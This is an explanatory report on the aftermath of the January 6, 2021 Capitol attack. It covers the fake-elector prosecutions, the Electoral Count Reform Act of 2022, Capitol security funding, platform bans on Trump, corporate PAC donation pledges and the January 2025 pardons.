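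The state's supreme court dismissed Griffin's appeal because he had missed a filing deadline, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2024. The Court had ruled two weeks earlier, in the Colorado case, that states may apply section 3 to their own officials. That ruling makes it doubtful that a state court can keep him out of federal office. Trump's clemency in January 2025 covered Griffin's federal conviction but not his ban from office, which only Congress can lift, because Mathew had based the ban on the Constitution and not on the conviction.

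### How many penalties stand

The five state prosecutions named 62 defendants, counting people once for each state that charged them. Five defendants pleaded guilty and received probation, and no case had reached trial by August 2026. Outside the criminal courts, three disbarments, Griffin's removal from office and the Wisconsin electors' promise remain in force.

Judges ended the Michigan case for lack of evidence, the Arizona case over a procedural mistake and the Nevada case for both reasons. Politics had the clearest effect in Georgia, where a prosecutor's misconduct had stalled the case and Trump's election then gave her successor a reason to abandon it. Defendants in several states call the prosecutions political. All five chief prosecutors were elected Democrats, but their party cannot explain the dismissals in Michigan and Nevada, where judges ruled on the evidence.

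## The Electoral Count Reform Act and the security of the Capitol

State prosecutors had to prove that signing rival electoral papers was a crime, but Congress could change the confusing 1887 law on counting electoral votes that had led people to think the papers were useful. It rewrote that law in December 2022. Congress also gave the Capitol Police more money and gave their chief a power he had lacked on the day of the attack. The new counting law was still in force in late 2026, partly because a president cannot repeal a statute alone.

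### What the 1887 law left open

The Electoral Count Act of 1887 grew out of the election of 1876, when four states sent Congress rival sets of electoral votes. The Constitution did not explain how to choose between them, so Congress set up a commission for that one election. Congress took another ten years to agree on permanent rules.

Those rules gave the states the most weight. If a state had settled a dispute under its existing laws at least six days before its electors met, Congress had to accept the result. If rival sets of votes still arrived, the House and Senate considered them separately, and if the chambers disagreed, Congress counted the votes the governor had certified. In 2020 only Biden's electors had governors' certificates, so the 1887 law favoured them at every stage.

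In a two-page memo, *January 6 scenario*, Eastman called the Electoral Count Act "likely unconstitutional" and proposed that Pence set it aside and act without asking anyone's permission. The day before the count, Pence's lawyer, Greg Jacob, examined a milder version of the plan in *Analysis of Professor Eastman's Proposals* (Jacob, 2021) and listed four breaches of the Act that Eastman had conceded. Pence would have had to take the states out of alphabetical order, skip the call for objections, send the dispute to state legislatures instead of the two chambers, and recess for longer than the law allowed.

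The plan therefore needed Pence to break the law. But the gaps in the law made the plan sound more respectable than it was:

- The Act did not limit the vice president's role, and it required him to open every paper "purporting to be" a certificate.
- It provided for rival sets of votes, so Eastman could describe the fake electors' papers as "dual slates".
- One representative and one senator could stop the count and send both chambers away to debate, as the old text in the U.S. Code (2021) shows.
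- A separate clause, from 1845, let a legislature appoint electors after election day if the state had "failed to make a choice" by voting.
- No rule fixed how many votes a candidate needed if Congress excluded some.

Jacob thought that if even one legislature had certified its own electors, there would have been a "strong argument" that the Act's rules on rival votes applied. The House and Senate would still have had to agree to replace the governor's slate, and Democrats controlled the House.

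Pence used new wording to exclude the unofficial papers. As he opened each state's votes, he announced that they were the only ones with a certificate from a state authority attached, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### How the 2022 law works

The *Electoral Count Reform Act* (2022) changed most of the steps between the November vote and the January count.

States must now appoint their electors on election day, under laws they passed before that day. Congress repealed the clause about failed elections, so a legislature can no longer decide after the vote that suspicions of fraud made the election fail. In *The Electoral Count Act*, the law professor Derek Muller (2022) told the Senate Rules Committee that no state had ever used the clause for a disaster. But people had proposed using it in Florida in 2000, and again in 2020, to let a legislature choose the electors itself.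 A state may now extend voting only for "force majeure events that are extraordinary and catastrophic", and only as its existing laws allow. Muller defended keeping some emergency rule because the attacks of September 11, 2001 happened on the day of a primary election in New York.

The governor must issue a certificate naming the state's electors at least six days before they vote. It must carry the state's seal and a security feature. Congress must treat it as "conclusive" unless a state or federal court orders a new certificate before the electors meet, in which case the new one replaces it. Federal courts' decisions on federal questions about a certificate also bind Congress. The law no longer has a procedure for choosing between rival slates, because each state should have only one valid certificate.

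A presidential or vice-presidential candidate who thinks a certificate is wrong or missing can bring a federal claim before a special three-judge court in the federal district that contains the state capital. The loser can ask the Supreme Court to review the decision directly, and the timetable is meant to produce a final order by the day before the electors vote. Recounts and challenges under state law continue in the usual courts.

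At the count, the vice president now performs "solely ministerial duties" and cannot settle disputes alone. He opens only the votes of electors certified by a governor, so uncertified slates like those of 2020 are excluded.

Members of Congress can still object, but one-fifth of the House and one-fifth of the Senate must sign. With no more than four vacancies in each chamber, that means 87 representatives and 20 senators. The law permits two grounds:

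- the state's electors were not lawfully certified
- an elector's vote was not "regularly given"

Debate now lasts at most two hours per state, and excluding votes still takes a majority in each chamber. Congress also kept the old limits on recesses. Under the U.S. Code's *Counting electoral votes in Congress* (2022), a chamber can recess during a dispute only until 10 a.m. the next day, not counting Sundays. If the count is unfinished after five days, neither chamber can recess again.

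### The objections of 2021 under the new thresholds

The old law required just one signature from each chamber, but the objectors of January 2021 collected more. The Congressional Research Service counted them.

| Objection | Representatives who signed | Senators who signed | House vote (for–against) | Senate vote (for–against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 2021 | 59 | 8 | 121–303 | 6–93 |
| Pennsylvania, 2021 | 78 | 1 | 138–282 | 7–92 |
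| Needed since 2022 | 87 | 20 | Majority | Majority |

The signatures on the Arizona objection would have fallen short of the new thresholds by 28 representatives and 12 senators, and those on the Pennsylvania objection by nine representatives and 19 senators. But the House threshold of 87 would probably not have stopped either objection, because more than 87 representatives voted for each. Nobody had a reason to collect that many signatures at the time.

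The Electoral Count Reform Act's threshold of 20 senators would have blocked the objections raised on January 6. About a dozen senators had said before the session that they would object, and the riot reduced their number. Eight senators signed the Arizona objection before the break-in, and six voted for it that night.

The new thresholds might also have changed the course of the afternoon. The count began soon after 1 p.m., and within minutes the chambers separated to debate an objection to Arizona's electoral votes. A count with no objections usually takes well under an hour, so Congress would probably have finished before the crowd broke in at 2:13. The attackers could still have hurt people, but they would have been too late to stop the count.

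The thresholds would also have blocked a Democratic objection to Ohio's votes in 2005, which only 31 representatives and one senator supported. They might not have blocked the 1969 objection to a North Carolina elector who should have voted for Richard Nixon but chose George Wallace. Only 37 representatives and six senators signed that objection, but 170 representatives and 33 senators voted for it, and Muller thinks it could have reached one-fifth of each chamber. One-fifth seems a sensible threshold because it would have stopped the protest objections and might have let through a real dispute about a vote.

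The Act's limit on the grounds for objection does less. Both objections in 2021 claimed that votes were not "regularly given", and Congress kept that phrase without defining it. Muller and another law professor, Richard Pildes, argue that it covers only problems that arise after a state has appointed its electors, such as an elector voting under duress. But members used it in 2021 to object to registration deadlines and postal ballots, and the new text does not expressly bar such objections.

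### How exclusions change the majority

The Twelfth Amendment requires a winner to have a majority of the electors "appointed", which is 270 when all 538 are appointed. Lawyers had argued for two centuries about whether that number changes if Congress throws out some votes.

Under the 2022 law, whether a successful objection lowers the total number of appointed electors depends on the ground for the objection. If Congress finds that a state's electors were not lawfully certified, they are treated as never appointed, and the total falls. If it finds only that their votes were not regularly given, the electors still count as appointed and the total stays at 538.

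If Pennsylvania's electors had not been lawfully certified and Congress had excluded their 20 votes in January 2021, the total would have dropped from 538 to 518 and the majority from 270 to 260. Biden would still have won with 286 votes, though larger exclusions would have had greater effects.

| Votes excluded from the 2020 result | Biden | Trump | If the electors were not lawfully certified | If the votes were not regularly given |
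|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 306 | 232 | 270 needed; Biden wins | 270 needed; Biden wins |
| Pennsylvania (20) | 286 | 232 | 260 needed; Biden wins | 270 needed; Biden wins |
| Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania (47) | 259 | 232 | 246 needed; Biden wins | 270 needed; House chooses |
| All seven states with fake electors (84) | 222 | 232 | 228 needed; Trump wins | 270 needed; House chooses |

When nobody has a majority, the House chooses the president, and each state's delegation has one vote. Republicans controlled 27 of the 50 delegations in the House that met in January 2021, so it would probably have chosen Trump.

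The last row shows Eastman's calculation. In *January 6 scenario*, Pence would set aside seven states, announce that 228 votes were now enough and declare Trump re-elected. If Democrats insisted on 270, Pence would send the choice to the House. Congress has since accepted leaving electors out of the total if they were not lawfully certified, which is a reasonable reading of the Twelfth Amendment. But a majority of each chamber must now vote to exclude them. Muller defended the rule because it makes the House less likely to have to choose the president.

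### How Congress passed it

Senators Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill on July 20, 2022. Both parties had reasons to want it. In *The Electoral Count Reform Act*, Collins (2022) told the Senate Rules Committee that members of both parties had raised frivolous objections in four of the past six presidential elections.

The House passed a different bill in September, sponsored by Liz Cheney and the California Democrat Zoe Lofgren. It set the threshold for objections at one-third of each chamber. Nine Republicans voted for it, as WV MetroNews (2022) reported, and none of the nine was due to return to the House the following January.

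The Senate bill drew much more Republican support. The Rules Committee approved it 14 to 1 on September 27, with Mitch McConnell's support. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had filed the Arizona objection, cast the only vote against it, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz votes against bipartisan bill to prevent another Jan. 6* (2022). He argued that it would weaken Congress's ability to respond to voter fraud. The Office of Senator Susan Collins' *Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* (2022) lists 39 cosponsors, including both parties' Senate leaders.

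Party leaders then attached the Senate version to a $1.7 trillion spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. The Senate approved the package 68 to 29 on December 22, the day the House January 6 committee published its report. The House approved it 225 to 201 the next day, and Biden signed it on December 29. Republicans took control of the House five days later. Because members voted on the whole package, the final votes are weak evidence of support for the counting rules. The committee vote and the list of cosponsors are better evidence that many Republican senators wanted them.

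### The count of January 2025

Kamala Harris presided over the first count under the new law on January 6, 2025, and announced 312 electoral votes for Trump and 226 for herself. Nobody objected, and the session lasted about half an hour.

Some House Democrats had tried to object at every previous count of a Republican victory this century, in 2001, 2005 and 2017, and a few people outside Congress wanted them to do so again. In December 2024 two lawyers, Evan Davis and David Schulte, argued in The Hill that Congress should reject Trump's electoral votes because section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment barred him from office. They claimed that a vote for a disqualified candidate was not "regularly given", a phrase the law does not define. No member of Congress took up the argument.

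The session therefore worked, but it barely tested the law. Harris had conceded the day after the election, every governor had issued a certificate, and nobody sent rival votes. As of the December 2024 Congressional Research Service report, no candidate had used the law's fast court procedure.

### Later Republican election bills

Congress has not amended the Act. The main Republican election bills of 2026 deal with stages of an election before the electoral count. In January, House Republicans proposed the Make Elections Great Again Act, which would require photo identification and proof of citizenship and stop states from mailing ballots to every voter, according to AP's *House Republicans propose voting changes as Trump administration eyes the midterms* (2026).

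A similar measure that Trump supports, the SAVE America Act, stalled in the Senate because it lacked the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. The Moderate Voice's *Republicans control Congress, so why is Trump's SAVE America Act stuck?* (2026) reported in July that Senate Republicans had not abolished the filibuster, although Trump had asked them to. A bill to repeal the counting law would face the same obstacle.

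Election officials can be pressured without any change in the counting law. In the week that House Republicans published their bill, FBI agents searched the election headquarters of Fulton County, Georgia, for ballots from 2020. The law professor Michael Dorf (2022) had warned in *The Electoral Count Act Reform Bill is Actually Pretty Good* that the rule about the vice president was sensible but "hardly adequate". Trump had turned to Pence only after failing with state, local and other federal officials. The certificate and court rules address part of this concern because they govern what a governor sends to Congress, but they offer little protection to the county staff who count the ballots.

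### Can one Congress bind the next?

The oldest objection to any counting law is that Congress may have no power to pass one. The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, and Eastman wrote that it would be a "constitutional no-no" for an earlier legislature to make them for a later one. In 2024 he was still making a similar argument about the new Act. Some scholars not involved in Trump's plan had raised the same doubt about the 1887 law. The conservative scholar Rob Natelson agrees with Eastman that the 1887 law did not bind Congress, but disagrees that the vice president could therefore act alone.

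In defense of the law, Berry and Craig (2022), of the libertarian Cato Institute, told the Senate that the Constitution's instructions are too sparse for the count to run smoothly without a statute. Muller pointed out that the House and Senate adopt the law's procedures by resolution a few days before each count, so each new Congress consents to the rules it follows.

Schwartztol (2024) argues in *The Constitutional Underpinnings of the ECRA* that states can know what electoral certificates to send only if an earlier Congress has told them. Since 1933, the Twentieth Amendment has required each new Congress to begin on January 3, after the states have appointed their electors and the electors have voted. If a new Congress invented its own test for valid certificates at that point, no state could still meet it.

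This is a good reason to want a binding law, but it leaves open who could enforce one against members who chose to ignore it. Courts might refuse to intervene, because they sometimes leave disputes inside Congress for Congress to settle. In 2021, Jacob warned Pence of a possible standoff with "no neutral arbiter available to break the impasse". Stephen Siegel, a scholar of the 1887 law, thinks its drafters accepted this. In an article that Portside reposted, he said they wanted to "bind Congress' conscience" even if nobody could enforce the law.

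The limit on the vice president has a stronger constitutional basis than the rest of the act. The Twelfth Amendment requires the vice president to open the certificates, then switches to the passive voice: "the votes shall then be counted". Muller thinks this change means that someone else does the counting, and Congress has appointed its own tellers to count the votes since 1793. Even if a court struck down the whole statute, a vice president's claim to choose the winner would still be weak.

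### What majorities and governors could still do

The signature thresholds stop small groups from forcing a debate, but the law would not stop majorities of both chambers from voting in bad faith to exclude a state's votes. In 2021, about two-thirds of the House Republicans who voted supported the Pennsylvania objection, but fewer than one in seven of the Republican senators did. A future Senate would need to be very different from that one to overturn a clear result. Muller conceded that "No law can prevent all mischief" but argued that clear rules at least help members who intend to follow them.

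Congress could also fail to count the votes unintentionally. The House cannot do ordinary business until it elects a Speaker, which in January 2023 took 15 ballots and lasted until the early hours of January 7. There were no electoral votes to count that year, but the counting law has no provision for a similar deadlock on the day of a count.

Two Republican governors, Doug Ducey of Arizona and Brian Kemp of Georgia, certified Biden's electors in 2020 despite pressure from Trump, but a future governor might refuse. Under the 2022 law, Congress can count only the votes of electors with a certificate, and if a state appoints none, the total number of electors falls. If the refusal stood, the candidate who won the state would lose its electoral votes, and the opponent would need fewer votes for a majority.

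Critics of the bill worried that candidates would have only six days to challenge a governor in court. Muller replied that the six days are a last resort. States set their own, earlier deadlines. In 2020, for example, Delaware certified its electors on November 18, about a month before they voted. Courts can also order officials to perform duties that leave them no discretion.

In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary election because they distrusted the voting machines. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify it, and the legal dispute took about 48 hours. They then certified the result by two votes to one, with Couy Griffin voting no. That September a judge removed Griffin from office for his part in the attack on the Capitol.

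Before the 2024 election, Georgia's State Election Board passed a rule that let county officials make a "reasonable inquiry" before certifying results, but a judge blocked it in October. These cases are encouraging, but they involved county officials. Nobody yet knows how quickly a court could overcome a governor who defied its order with a presidency at stake.

No losing side has yet tested the Electoral Count Reform Act. It has governed one count, and the losers of that election accepted the result. The next count is in January 2029. JD Vance, who would preside if he were still vice president, told ABC News in February 2024 that in Pence's place he would have asked the disputed states for several slates of electors and let Congress fight over them. The 2022 law gives a vice president no power to do that.

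Even supporters of reform have doubted that it would matter in a real crisis. Dorf on Law's *Will Fixing the Electoral Count Act Avert Disaster?* (2022) found it "surprisingly difficult" to imagine a future election in which the new rules would decide the outcome, because two honest chambers would reach the right result under the old law and two dishonest ones could ignore the new one. But this leaves out the situation of 2021, when the problem was small groups in Congress and a pressured vice president. The new law suits that situation well, and Pence could have refused Trump more easily if he had been able to show him a sentence denying the vice president the power Trump wanted him to use.

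### Defending the building

The Electoral Count Reform Act did not address the physical security of the Capitol. In 2021 Michael Bolton, the inspector general of the Capitol Police, wrote a series of reports on the force's failures. He found that officers had carried riot shields that shattered on impact because the department had stored them badly, and that commanders had told the riot-control unit not to use its heavier non-lethal weapons. Three days before the attack, the department's intelligence analysts had warned that Congress itself was the target, but the department's plan for the day did not reflect the warning.

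Bolton made just over 100 recommendations on training, equipment, intelligence and planning. In December 2021 he told senators that the department had carried out only 30 of them. He had also checked about 200 improvements that the department claimed to have made, and found documents to support 61. The department has since reported carrying out most of the rest, but these figures are largely its own, and the 2021 check is a reason to treat them with some caution.

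The slow arrival of the National Guard led to a change in the law. Steven Sund, the Capitol Police chief, could not call for troops without the approval of the Capitol Police Board, whose members included the heads of security for the House and the Senate. He asked for Guard support on January 4, but they did not approve it. On the day of the attack he asked again at about 1 p.m. and got approval at 2:10. The Guard then waited for permission from the Pentagon, and the first troops reached the Capitol at about 5:20, after police had regained most of the building.

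The Capitol Police Emergency Assistance Act, which Biden signed in December 2021, lets the chief ask for the Guard in an emergency without the board's approval. That would have saved about 70 minutes on January 6, but it would not have shortened the wait at the Pentagon, which was more than twice as long. Washington's Guard answers to the president through the defence secretary, whereas a state's Guard normally answers to its governor, so a president could still refuse the chief's request.

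In July 2021 Congress also passed an emergency spending package that included about $520 million to repay the National Guard for protecting the Capitol, $300 million for stronger doors and windows and other security work, and about $70 million for the police. The Senate approved it 98 to 0 and the House 416 to 11, even though the parties were fighting over the investigation that summer.

| Fiscal year | Capitol Police budget |
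|---|---|
| 2021 (set before the attack) | $516 million |
| 2022 | $603 million |
| 2023 | $735 million |
| 2024 | $792 million |

The budget grew by more than half in three years, or by roughly 30 per cent after inflation. Some of the increase paid for things other than securing the building, such as protecting members of Congress from a growing number of threats.

The Department of Homeland Security gave the January 2025 electoral count its highest level of protection by designating it a National Special Security Event. This status puts the Secret Service in charge of planning and brings in other federal agencies. Presidential inaugurations routinely receive it, but no electoral count had before. Washington's mayor, Muriel Bowser, had asked for it, and the House January 6 committee had recommended it. Workers put up tall fences around the Capitol, and the day passed without violence. The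 designation covered only that session, so the January 2029 count will need a new decision.

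## Social media bans and donation freezes by companies

Congress took almost two years to rewrite the law on counting electoral votes, but companies acted within days of the attack because they didn't need a vote or a trial. Social media firms shut Trump out of his accounts, and more than 200 companies said they would stop or rethink their donations to the 147 members of Congress who had voted against counting some of Biden's electoral votes. Both measures were voluntary, so companies could also reverse them without anyone's approval. By the spring of 2023, Trump had all his accounts back and most corporate donors were giving again.

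### Trump's removal from the platforms

At 4:21 p.m. on January 6, Trump posted a video on Facebook and Instagram that told the crowd to go home. It also repeated his claim that the election was stolen and said, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed it 80 minutes later. At 6:07 he posted a statement claiming that "great patriots" had unfairly lost a landslide victory, and told his followers to "Remember this day forever!" Facebook removed it within eight minutes and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. On January 7 it extended the block "indefinitely", and at least until Biden took office. Facebook (2021) explained two weeks later that its first priority had been a peaceful transfer of power.

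Twitter locked Trump's account for 12 hours on the day of the attack, then closed it permanently on January 8. Twitter (2021) cited two new tweets, one saying that the 75 million Americans who had voted for him would have "a GIANT VOICE long into the future" and the other saying that he would not attend the inauguration. Neither mentioned violence, but Twitter said people were taking them as encouragement to repeat the attack.

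YouTube followed on January 12, removing a video under its rules against inciting violence and suspending Trump's channel for a week. It then extended the suspension without an end date.

### The Oversight Board's ruling

Facebook referred its suspension of Trump to the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that the company had created and funded. The board's rulings on individual cases bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. On May 5, 2021, the board upheld the suspension, finding that Trump's two posts had praised people who were committing violence and that his continued claims of fraud had helped create a serious risk of more violence.

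The Oversight Board objected to Facebook suspending Trump indefinitely. Facebook's rules allowed it to delete a post, suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently. According to the board's *Former President Trump's suspension*, the company had followed no published procedure and set no test for when Trump could return. It had also removed five earlier posts from his page for breaking its rules without restricting the account. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. A minority of members wanted suspended users to admit wrongdoing before they could return, but Facebook never made that a condition.

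In *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts* (2021), Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, noted that the board had not said how long the suspension should last. A month later Facebook set it at two years from January 7, 2021, and said it would then judge whether the danger had passed.

### How each ban ended

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 for $44 billion. In May he had called the ban on Trump a "mistake" because it alienated a large part of the country, and said he would reverse it, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reinstates Donald Trump's Twitter account following poll results* (2022). After the purchase he promised to set up a content moderation council before restoring anyone, but he held an online poll instead. More than 15 million accounts voted, 51.8 per cent of them for reinstatement, and Musk restored Trump's account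 on November 19.

Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, announced on January 25, 2023 that Trump could return. Clegg wrote that the risk to public safety "has sufficiently receded" (Michigan Public, 2023). On Fox News the same day, he said the "two-year clock" had run out (transcript in Media Matters' *Meta gives special exclusive interview to Fox News*, 2023). Trump's campaign had asked Meta that month to let him back. Trump could already use Twitter and his own site, Truth Social, so a longer ban would have done less to limit his reach, and it would have cost Meta a presidential campaign's advertising. Clegg did not give either as a reason.

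YouTube restored Donald Trump's channel in March 2023, saying it had weighed the risk of violence against voters' interest in hearing equally from the main candidates.

| Platform | Open-ended or permanent ban began | Access restored | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | January 8, 2021 | November 19, 2022 | 680 days |
| Facebook and Instagram | January 7, 2021 | February 9, 2023 | 763 days |
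| YouTube | January 12, 2021 | March 17, 2023 | 794 days |

The length in the YouTube row is measured from the first one-week suspension. Twitter's ban, which the company had called permanent, was the shortest of the three because the company was sold. Facebook's two-year ban lasted a month longer than planned.

Meta reinstated Trump with a warning that new violations could lead to another suspension of up to two years. It dropped that special penalty in July 2024, days before Republicans nominated him for president.

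### Whether the bans were wrong in principle

Some objections came from people with no sympathy for Trump. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called the Twitter ban "problematic" through her spokesman, who said lawmakers, not company managers, should set the limits on speech. Jack Dorsey, who ran Twitter at the time, defended the decision but thought it set a dangerous precedent. A handful of executives had cut a sitting president off from tens of millions of followers, and only Facebook offered any outside review. On this view, the reinstatements corrected a mistake and let voters hear again from a presidential candidate.

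Twitter had the weakest case for banning Trump, based on the wording of the posts. Internal messages that Musk released in December 2022 showed that the employees who first reviewed the two tweets saw no incitement in them.

The companies' defenders reply that private firms may choose what they publish, and that Trump could still call a press conference whenever he liked. The emergency was also real. On January 27, a week after the inauguration, the Department of Homeland Security warned that the heightened threat of violence would probably last for weeks. That is a good argument for a ban of weeks or months, but a weaker one for a ban of two years, most of which Trump spent out of office, although the Oversight Board accepted that a suspension could be long enough to deter. The complaint about private power also applies to the end of Twitter's ban, which was one man's decision too.

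### The settlements of 2025

In July 2021 Trump sued Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, claiming that they had censored him on the government's behalf. A federal judge dismissed the Twitter suit in May 2022 because the First Amendment restricts the government and, in the judge's view, Trump had not plausibly shown that officials were behind Twitter's decision to ban him. Trump appealed. All three companies settled after he won the 2024 election.

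| Company | Settled | Amount | Use of Trump's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | January 2025 | $25 million | $22 million for his presidential library |
| X (formerly Twitter) | February 2025 | About $10 million | Not announced |
| YouTube | September 2025 | $24.5 million | $22 million towards a new White House ballroom |

The three payments total almost $60 million, part of which went to other plaintiffs and legal fees. Meta and YouTube admitted no wrongdoing. Trump's legal claims were weak, and the companies had other reasons to want good relations with him, though his supporters can call the money compensation for censorship. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, were fighting federal antitrust cases, and Musk was working in Trump's White House when X settled. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, over dinner in November 2024 that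 they had to resolve the lawsuit before Zuckerberg could be "brought into the tent".

### The donation pledges

American companies cannot give their own money to candidates for Congress. They run political action committees, or PACs, which collect voluntary contributions from managers and shareholders and can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. After the attack, many of these PACs stopped giving to the 139 representatives and eight senators, often called the objectors, who had voted to reject electoral votes.

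Li and DiSalvo (2022), in *Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?*, used a CNN survey of 280 large companies whose PACs had given to objectors before 2021. Only 36 said they would stop donating to the objectors. Another 87 paused all their federal donations without targeting the objectors, and the rest announced no change or did not answer. Companies with more Democratic-leaning employees, customers and other followers were more likely to single out the objectors.

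Pledges that named the objectors also held better than general pauses. Through September 2021, nearly all the companies that had named the objectors gave them nothing, while those with a general pause began giving to them again from the second quarter. Li and DiSalvo found no systematic attempt to get around the pledges by giving to the legislators' other funds or through employees. But PBS reported that six months after the attack, Walmart, Pfizer, Intel, General Electric and AT&T were among the companies giving to party committees that helped elect objectors.

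### How much money came back

By June 2022, fifteen companies that had pledged not to donate to the members of Congress who objected to the 2020 election results were giving to them directly again, including Walmart, AT&T and Walgreens, according to journalist Judd Legum's count, reported by GBH (2022). Amazon resumed donations that September, after more than a year and a half, giving about $17,000 to nine of the objectors. Its spokesperson told Roll Call (2022) that the suspension "was not intended to be permanent".

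*Corporate Donations To The Election Objectors* (2023), by Accountable.US, a campaign group that wants to curb corporate influence in politics, compared the 2021–22 election cycle with the one before. It found that gifts to the objectors from big companies and trade associations had fallen 9.9 per cent, from $37.9 million to $34.1 million. Nearly half of the fall came from the fifth of donors that gave the objectors nothing. Of the 560 donors that gave in both cycles, 258 increased their giving. The five companies that gave the most had all announced a pause in donations.

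| Company | Position after the attack | Given to objectors, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Suspended contributions to objectors | $604,900 |
| Home Depot | Paused to review its giving | $450,000 |
| Lockheed Martin | Stopped while it reviewed its giving | $428,000 |
| Boeing | Stopped political contributions | $377,500 |
| UPS | Suspended all PAC contributions "for now" | $376,500 |

The comparison probably understates the penalty a little, because business PACs prefer incumbents and some of these members were first-time candidates in 2020 but incumbents by 2022. Even so, the $3.7 million drop was small, equal to about 1 per cent of the more than $350 million that TriplePundit reported the objectors raised for the 2022 elections.

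Academic studies find a clearer effect because they compare objectors with other Republicans. Meli and Gawehns, in *Guardians of Democracy?*, estimated that a House Republican who had voted to uphold the 2020 result received nearly $180,000 more from the PACs of Fortune 500 companies than an objector did. The figure covers a single election cycle, so some of the gap may predate the attack. Cohen (2025), in *For Reputation's Sake*, avoided this problem by tracking how each group's donations changed over time. He found a "sharp but declining penalty" in the 2022 and 2024 cycles, including from large companies that had never made a pledge.

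### Which companies kept their word

CREW's *Corporate America has largely abandoned its post-January 6 promises on democracy* is the longest-running tally. CREW, a watchdog group in Washington, followed nearly 250 companies for more than four years. By the end, 15 had kept their pledges, including Salesforce and Expedia, down from 37 in August 2024, according to a release carried by Public (2024). The biotechnology company Biogen, which had spoken up for "the rule of law" after the attack, started giving again in October 2024. Hewlett Packard had promised to close its PAC but later donated to objectors.

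CREW's count is a fair measure of how long the pledges lasted, but it doesn't reliably show how many companies lied, because only six had promised to stop these donations permanently. Most of the others had promised a pause or a review. The Public Affairs Council, a trade body for corporate lobbyists, said that most Fortune 500 companies had tightened their criteria for giving, according to Roll Call's *PAC money to electoral count objectors fell 10 percent* (2023).

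CREW reports that corporate PACs donated nearly $22 million in 2021, more than $42 million in 2023 and over $49 million in 2024 to a group of recipients that includes Trump and newer members of Congress who repeated his claims about the 2020 election. Some of the growth therefore comes from a longer list of recipients.

### Why the donors came back

Corporate PACs give mainly to get meetings. CREW quotes Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, telling employees that politicians hold events and weekend retreats, and that "the reason you go is because the PAC writes a check". Nearly two-thirds of House Republicans were objectors, including Kevin McCarthy and his deputy Steve Scalise. Once Republicans looked likely to win the House in 2022, a company that still refused to fund objectors was giving up access to the chamber's likely leaders. Most business PACs resumed before that election.

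Mike Johnson of Louisiana, another objector, received $480,250 from corporate PACs in 2022. He became Speaker in October 2023 and took in more than $1.9 million in 2024. *Contributions as Usual*, an earlier paper on the same question as Cohen's, found that large government contractors were less likely than other firms to avoid donating to objectors.

Companies that kept their pledges were at a disadvantage because their competitors could buy the access they had given up. Some companies gave nothing, but 76 companies and trade associations at least doubled their gifts to objectors between the 2020 and 2022 cycles.

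Public attention discouraged companies from donating to the objectors while it lasted. Cohen found that better-known companies were more likely to avoid donating to them, which fits a concern for reputation more than a settled principle. Legum thought some of the pledges had been "definitely just marketing". Still, the drop in donations lasted longer than some others. *The Price of Political Ties*, a study of corporate PACs from 2000 to 2024, found that their donations to Republicans in competitive districts fell by 70 per cent after fatal school shootings but returned to normal within nine months. The objectors were still losing donations in a second election cycle, though the loss was smaller than in the first.

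## The pardons of January 2025

On the evening of January 20, 2025, hours after he took office again, Trump signed a proclamation of clemency for almost 1,600 people, ending nearly all the federal criminal penalties for the attack. Companies, by contrast, lifted their bans and resumed their donations one at a time, over several years.

### What Trump signed

The text is little more than a page long in the Federal Register's *Granting Pardons and Commutation of Sentences for Certain Offenses* (2025). Trump gave two reasons for it, ending an injustice and beginning "a process of national reconciliation". He then did three things:

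- He commuted the sentences of 14 named people to the time they had already served.
- He pardoned everyone else "convicted of offenses related to events that occurred at or near" the Capitol on January 6, 2021.
- He ordered the attorney general to seek dismissal with prejudice of all pending indictments for conduct related to those events.

The 14 were nine Oath Keepers, including Stewart Rhodes, and five Proud Boys. Enrique Tarrio was not on the list, so he received a full pardon, although he had led the Proud Boys and had the longest sentence of any January 6 defendant. David Dempsey also received a full pardon, five months after he was sentenced to 20 years for attacking police. Thomas Caldwell, whom a jury had acquitted of seditious conspiracy, got only a commutation, which had no effect on his sentence because it was already time served. Trump did not explain in the proclamation how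 he had chosen the 14.

According to WTTW's *Donald Trump Commutes Sentences of Proud Boys and Oath Keepers Leaders* (2025), a pardon restores civil rights such as gun ownership and ends probation early, but a commutation does not restore those rights. The 14 people whose sentences Trump commuted were therefore still felons after the proclamation. In 2026 the Justice Department asked the courts to cancel convictions that Trump had left in place.

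### The pending cases

About 300 defendants had not yet been convicted. Prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop a federal case, and judges nearly always give it. They did so here, but several refused to dismiss with prejudice, which would have barred prosecutors from bringing the same charges again. Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused two days after the proclamation, in *United States of America v. Cody Page Carter Connell*. The refusals made little practical difference because the usual five-year deadline for charging the same people again ran out in January 2026, when Trump still had three years in office.

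The Justice Department later claimed that these defendants had received pardons too. Columbus (2026), in *Did Trump Already Pardon the Alleged Jan. 5, 2021, Pipe Bomber?*, traced the claim to prosecutors' September 2025 brief against LaMonica McIver, a Democratic congresswoman charged with assaulting federal officers outside an immigration detention centre. She had complained that the department dropped the same charge against rioters. Prosecutors answered that the rioters were not comparable because Trump had pardoned all of them, including those awaiting trial, and that 26 people with pending cases had obtained certificates of pardon. But those certificates applied "only to convictions", and Trump would not have needed to order the dismissal of pending cases if he had already pardoned the defendants.

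### The review that Trump skipped

Most people who want a presidential pardon have to petition the Justice Department's pardon attorney. *The Jan. 6 Pardons* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the normal steps. An applicant waits at least five years, then discloses all past arrests, debts and lawsuits and supplies three character references from outside the family. The pardon attorney's staff interview neighbours and employers and invite any victims to comment. The attorney general then sends the president a recommendation.

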